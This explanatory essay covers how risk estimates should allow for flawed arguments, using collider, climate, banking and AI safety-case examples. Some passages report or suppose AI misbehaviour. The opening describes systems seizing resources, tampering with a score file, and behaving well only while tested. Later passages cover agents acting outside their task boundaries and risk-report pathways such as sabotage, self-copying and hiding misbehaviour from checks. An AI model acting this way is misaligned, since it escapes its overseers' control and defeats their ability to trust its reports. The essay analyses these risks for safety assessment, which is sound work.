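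Turner and colleagues recall a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, including everyone on it, into computing resources. A system that pursued the proof regardless of the harm would have to consider actions that are not steps in a proof, such as seizing computers.

Some people argue that training could produce such a system even for an abstract task, though they admit this is speculative. Planning, including planning which lines of thought to pursue, helps solve hard problems. A general problem-solving method may also be easier for training to find than one directed only at the task, and it may work better if it infers where the problems come from. For instance, a system that writes captions for photographs will do better if it knows how people describe things. This matters less in mathematics,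 where the right answer doesn't depend on who asked the question.

Finally, a system with a model of the world may develop goals about the world. For example, a tendency to explore might help a system find proofs and then lead it to explore the computer network it runs on.

This last step is the weakest. A weather program models storms without preferring one to another. Training can also work against such a tendency. If it rewards each answer separately, a system that gives a worse answer now for a later benefit will score lower, and training will tend to remove that behaviour. This protection is weaker when developers train a system for long tasks in the real world, because they want it to plan ahead.

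For an ordinary chess program, we can decide between the two views by reading the code. If the search covers only board positions and the only output is a legal move, the program is confined to its task. Nobody can read a trained network in this way, so researchers would need experiments. Kenneth Li and others tested whether a network holds and uses information about the Othello board. Researchers could test in the same way whether a network holds and uses information about the computer it runs on or the people who check its answers.

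Researchers could also give a chess-playing system access to the file that records the result. Changing the file would raise its score in some trials and make no difference in others. A system that changes the file only when this raises its score may care only about the score, but its task has not been properly confined to the chess game. If it repeatedly changes the file when this does not raise its score, it has probably acquired some other aim. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because a system that recognises a test may have a reason to behave well until the test is over.

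In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had acted outside the boundaries assumed in their tasks. These cases show that developers can't rely on a boundary just because it is assumed in the task description. They are not evidence that a program limited to chess moves would act outside its boundaries, since the agents worked with real computer systems.

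## How should a risk estimate allow for the formal model being wrong?

Kovarik and colleagues doubt that anyone can solve a formal model rich enough to test the argument for extinction, but people still have to decide which AI systems to build. Calculating the probability of other rare disasters raises the same difficulty, because the calculation uses a formal model and its result is a good guide only if that model is adequate.

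### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not simply adopt this figure. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may have a flaw that its authors missed. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens, *A* that the argument is sound, and ¬*A* that it is flawed. The probability that readers need is

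P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which here is one in a billion. Suppose a reader finds the argument very solid and puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. Suppose the reader also thinks that, even with a flaw, the chance of catastrophe would be only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

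The same applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, because that claim makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second. Authors can't solve the problem by including an estimate of their own chance of error, since that estimate becomes part of the argument and may also be wrong.

### How often is a careful argument flawed?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its formal model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. Their formal model applies it to particular bodies with particular positions, speeds and masses, and leaves out others. They then calculate the chance of a collision. The argument is sound if the theory (*T*) and the formal model (*M*) are adequate for the purpose and the calculations (*C*) are correct. If mistakes in the calculations are equally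 likely whether or not the rest is adequate,

P(*A*) = P(*T*) P(*M* | *T*) P(*C*).

If the probabilities of being correct are 99.99, 99 and 99.9 per cent, the chance of a flaw is about 1.1 per cent, mostly from the formal model.

Calculations go wrong even when a great deal depends on them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on a faulty formal model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

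To estimate how common errors are, Ord and colleagues collected figures from several fields. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

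None of these figures measures the reliability of safety reports. Hospital staff have less time than physicists to check their calculations, and many rounding errors make no difference to a paper's conclusion. But a rough figure is enough for the argument. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand, the chance of a flaw must be far below one in a million for readers to take an estimate of one in a billion at face value. These records give no evidence that people are that reliable.

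Particle physics provides a more direct example. Some people feared that a collider opening near New York around 2000 might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same form. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

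The safety argument did have a gap, though as far as anyone can tell it concealed no danger. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite billions of years of natural collisions. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets have been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. They then corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

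### The number nobody knows

Finding a flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for confidence but is not in itself evidence of danger. Readers then have to rely on whatever else they know. They have a long record of past impacts for asteroids but may know very little about a new kind of machine, in which case P(*X* | ¬*A*) is largely a guess.

The guess matters a great deal. This table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

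| Report's estimate | Revised estimate, if P(*X* given a flaw) is 1 in 10 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

In the row for one in a billion, the revised estimate varies by a factor of 50,000 depending on the guess, so the formula can't replace the report's figure with a more accurate one. It can show when a lower figure from the report makes almost no difference. In the first two columns of revised estimates, for example, the values barely change when the report's figure drops from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

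Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what the number should be, so they work out how small it must be for a risk to be acceptable. When they wrote, CERN's Large Hadron Collider was about to start, and critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, killing 6.5 billion people. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent. They don't claim that the chance was higher than this, but they argue that nobody had given good reasons for thinking it was lower.

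An estimate of one in a billion should rise to allow for a possible flaw in the report, because it has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. By the same reasoning, a probability extremely close to 1 should come down. With a moderate estimate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the figure is too high as too low, and a small chance of a flaw makes little difference. If a report puts the chance at 10 per cent, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw can move it only to somewhere between 9.99 and 10.09 per cent. The correction therefore matters mainly for very small estimates, provided that the chance of a flaw is itself small.

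### Does the method forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that the method gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of any plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out.

Philosophers know a version of this objection as Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block a project by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that people have to consider the expertise of those who raise the alarm. Price adds that the objection is weak against concerns about AI, because the probabilities that worried experts give are far from tiny. Since dismissing a real catastrophe would do so much harm, Price thinks the burden of proof falls on those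 who want to dismiss the concern.

These replies are reasonable, but they rely on judgements that the formula can't supply. Someone has to decide which mechanisms are plausible, whose warnings to take seriously, and how many expected deaths an experiment is worth.

Ord and colleagues also allow for their own argument being wrong. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the estimate should be one in a million. The combined estimate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

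### When does a second argument help?

The most useful remedy that Ord and colleagues offer is to combine independent arguments, because this reduces P(¬*A*) without requiring a better estimate of P(*X* | ¬*A*). If two arguments each show that a machine is safe, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Now suppose both arguments rely on the same assumption, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. Each argument still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, but the chance that both are flawed is now about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their flaws were independent. Adding a third argument that relies on the same assumption barely lowers this chance, because all three fail if the assumption is false.

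A 2008 analysis of possible black holes at CERN does better by giving further arguments in case the earlier ones are wrong. It first argues, from several physical theories, that any tiny black hole would decay at once. If that is wrong, the black hole would be dangerous only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, which physicists think unlikely. If that is wrong too, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

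But separate arguments can still come from the same kind of people. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, notes that all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety for CERN came from its own theory division. Johnson also describes how the official reasoning kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 others showed that this one might. A 2003 report relied on the black holes decaying. In 2004 a scientist who had pioneered the theory of that decay questioned it, and CERN commissioned the new analysis. Johnson does not conclude that the collider was dangerous, but this history makes it hard to believe that the chance of an error in the safety case was very small.

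Repeated checks can fail together too. In 2007 one of the collider's magnets burst during a test because its designers had missed a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had failed to catch the mistake. If each review had had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding it, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times. The reviewers were more likely all looking in the same wrong places.

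### Choosing a plan when the formal model is in doubt

Someone who can't resolve their doubts about a formal model still has to act. Suppose the timber merchant may deliver 160 or 100 units of wood, and the workshop has to choose its plan before it knows which.

| Plan | Profit with 160 units | Profit with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 40 chairs | 800 | 500 |
| 20 tables | 600 | 600 |

If *p* is the probability of the larger delivery, the chairs earn 800*p* + 500(1 − *p*) = 500 + 300*p* on average, which is more than 600 when *p* is above one third. If the owner knows only that *p* is between 40 and 60 per cent, the chairs average between 620 and 680, and a more precise figure would not change the plan. If *p* could be between 20 and 60 per cent, the range is 560 to 680 and the choice is less clear.

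Robust decision methods select a plan that does acceptably well under every formal model on a list. The simplest is a worst-case rule, which selects the plan with the highest minimum result, in this case the tables. This guarantees 600 and requires no probabilities, but it costs the owner 200 whenever all the wood arrives. If that happens nine weeks in ten, the tables earn 170 less per week on average.

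Another robust rule gives the opposite answer. It minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's profit and the best profit available in the same circumstances. The largest regret is 100 for the chairs and 200 for the tables, so the chairs are the better choice under this rule. The owner therefore has to decide what kind of failure to guard against. If the owner must pay 550 in rent on Friday, guaranteed profit matters most and the tables are the better choice. If the owner can borrow to cover a bad week, there is less reason to give up the chairs' higher average profit.

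A robust plan protects only against the possibilities on the list, and the worst-case rule depends heavily on what the list includes. If the owner adds the possibility that no wood arrives, both plans earn nothing in the worst case, and the rule no longer favours either. The same rule would forbid a collider experiment as soon as the list included the end of the world, however improbable, unless not running the experiment could end just as badly. The objection about the pencil is therefore much stronger against this rule than against Ord and colleagues, who still weigh disasters by their probability.

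Sometimes the owner can get more information before choosing. If the two deliveries are equally likely, making chairs is the better choice without that information, and it averages 650. An owner who phones the merchant first can make chairs when there is plenty of wood and tables when there isn't. That averages 700, so the call is worth up to 50.

### The way out of model-land

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can compare many predictions with what happened, from "climate-like" tasks, such as predicting the climate in 2100, where they can't. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which people judge simulations against other simulations and treat the results as facts about the real one. Nobody in model-land can give a probability to a "Big Surprise", an important event that the formal model can't represent.

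Running a simulation many times doesn't correct for errors in the model itself. Weather forecasters start each run from slightly different conditions to allow for small errors in their measurements. But if the equations are slightly wrong, every run contains the same error, which can grow until the forecast is badly misleading. Thompson and Smith add that combining several imperfect formal models doesn't necessarily give a reliable probability either. Adding more detail may not help, and can make the results less accurate.

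One recommendation for weather-like tasks is to test forecasts repeatedly on new data, which shows how far ahead they are useful. For instance, forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, which gave aid organisations enough time to act. A detailed weather forecast for a date a year away is less informative than the average weather for that time of year, so it is not worth using, even if it comes from the best simulation available.

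Climate-like tasks require expert judgement about how far to trust the formal model. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a range that contained 90 per cent of its simulations' results for global temperature in 2100. Its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling within that range, so they raised the chance of a result outside it from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent.

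Under Ord and colleagues' formula, there must be at least a 26 per cent chance that the simulations are flawed to raise the total probability of a temperature outside the range to 33 per cent. This assumes that every flaw would put the real temperature outside the range. If some would leave it inside, the chance of a flaw must be higher. Doubt about a formal model can therefore greatly change a moderate estimate too, if the doubt is large enough.

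This kind of judgement is difficult to check, because the experts who made it had worked on the simulations themselves and nobody will know the temperature in 2100 for decades. But presenting the simulations' 90 per cent as the real probability would also be a judgement, namely that the simulations are perfect. Thompson and Smith point out that the panel's experts did not believe this.

### What bank supervisors recommend

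Banks use formal models to price loans and estimate losses, and their supervisors have tried to make questioning these models routine. American supervisors issued guidance on "model risk" in April 2011 and replaced it on April 17, 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. The old guidance applied to all banking organisations, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The new guidance is mainly for those with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding.

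The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who understand the formal model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks should compare the model's results with real outcomes and keep checking as conditions change. They should also consider the combined risk from formal models that share assumptions, data or methods, because such models can all fail at once. A sound formal model can still be very risky if someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

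These are ways to find faults and limit the damage without estimating P(¬*A*). Skipping that estimate makes sense when a bank can compare thousands of loans with its predictions, but less so when it faces a crisis unlike any in its records.

The definition of a "model" also leaves out simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules with no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88 per cent of spreadsheets. Robodebt's income averaging was also simple arithmetic, so a similar definition would probably have excluded it.

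The guidance also doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the Federal Reserve describes as new and changing fast. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about them.

### Do AI developers estimate their own chance of error?

AI developers have borrowed a different practice, the safety case, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Like the report on a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, a safety case supports its conclusion only if its argument is sound.

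The most detailed public example from 2026 is Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August. One part considers whether an AI system might use its access to an organisation's computers to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. A blog post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It breaks the risk into factors and rates most of them in words, from "very low" to "high".

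Anthropic states its main claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and gives no number for the chance that its argument is wrong. It lists ways the argument could fail, including that its systems may be better at hiding their behaviour than it believes, but without numbers readers can't tell how much such a failure would matter. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly changes the estimate if "very unlikely" means 1 in 50, but could account for most of the risk if it means 1 in a million.

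A rough numerical range would help readers more than an ambiguous word. The numbers might still seem more precise than they are, because nobody has a record of similar systems to base them on.

One of Anthropic's two especially important claims is that the eight pathways are sufficient. The blog post's author finds the support for this unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of others. That effort is some evidence, but it is weakest against dangers nobody has imagined.

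The other claim is that the systems are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks. Many of the later claims depend on this one, because they treat finding no evidence of serious misalignment as a sign that there is none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of serious misalignment was 10 per cent before any checks, and that the checks detect it 99 per cent of the time if the system can't hide it and never if it can. If hiding is impossible, finding nothing reduces the chance to 0.11 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the system can hide misalignment, finding nothing reduces it only to 0.66 per cent, which is six times as high. Even if the checks always detected misalignment that the system couldn't hide, the chance would still be 0.55 per cent. Reducing it further would require a different kind of evidence, such as evidence about what the system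 can hide.

Arguments about safety can also fail for more ordinary reasons than a faulty theory about AI, such as a safeguard not running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in its exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded a verdict that it had published in February.

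OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It admits there that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A sealed computer and a program that monitors a system's reasoning probably do, but two monitors that read the same reasoning may miss the same thing.

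Outside reviewers can help to judge whether an argument is sound. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They released the report with an internal review and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a report from February 2026, METR judges for each major claim whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. This is an informal way of assessing P(*A*).

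These reviewers don't yet have the position that bank supervisors recommend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced terms that give outside evaluators more access, and METR expects its future reviews to follow different rules.
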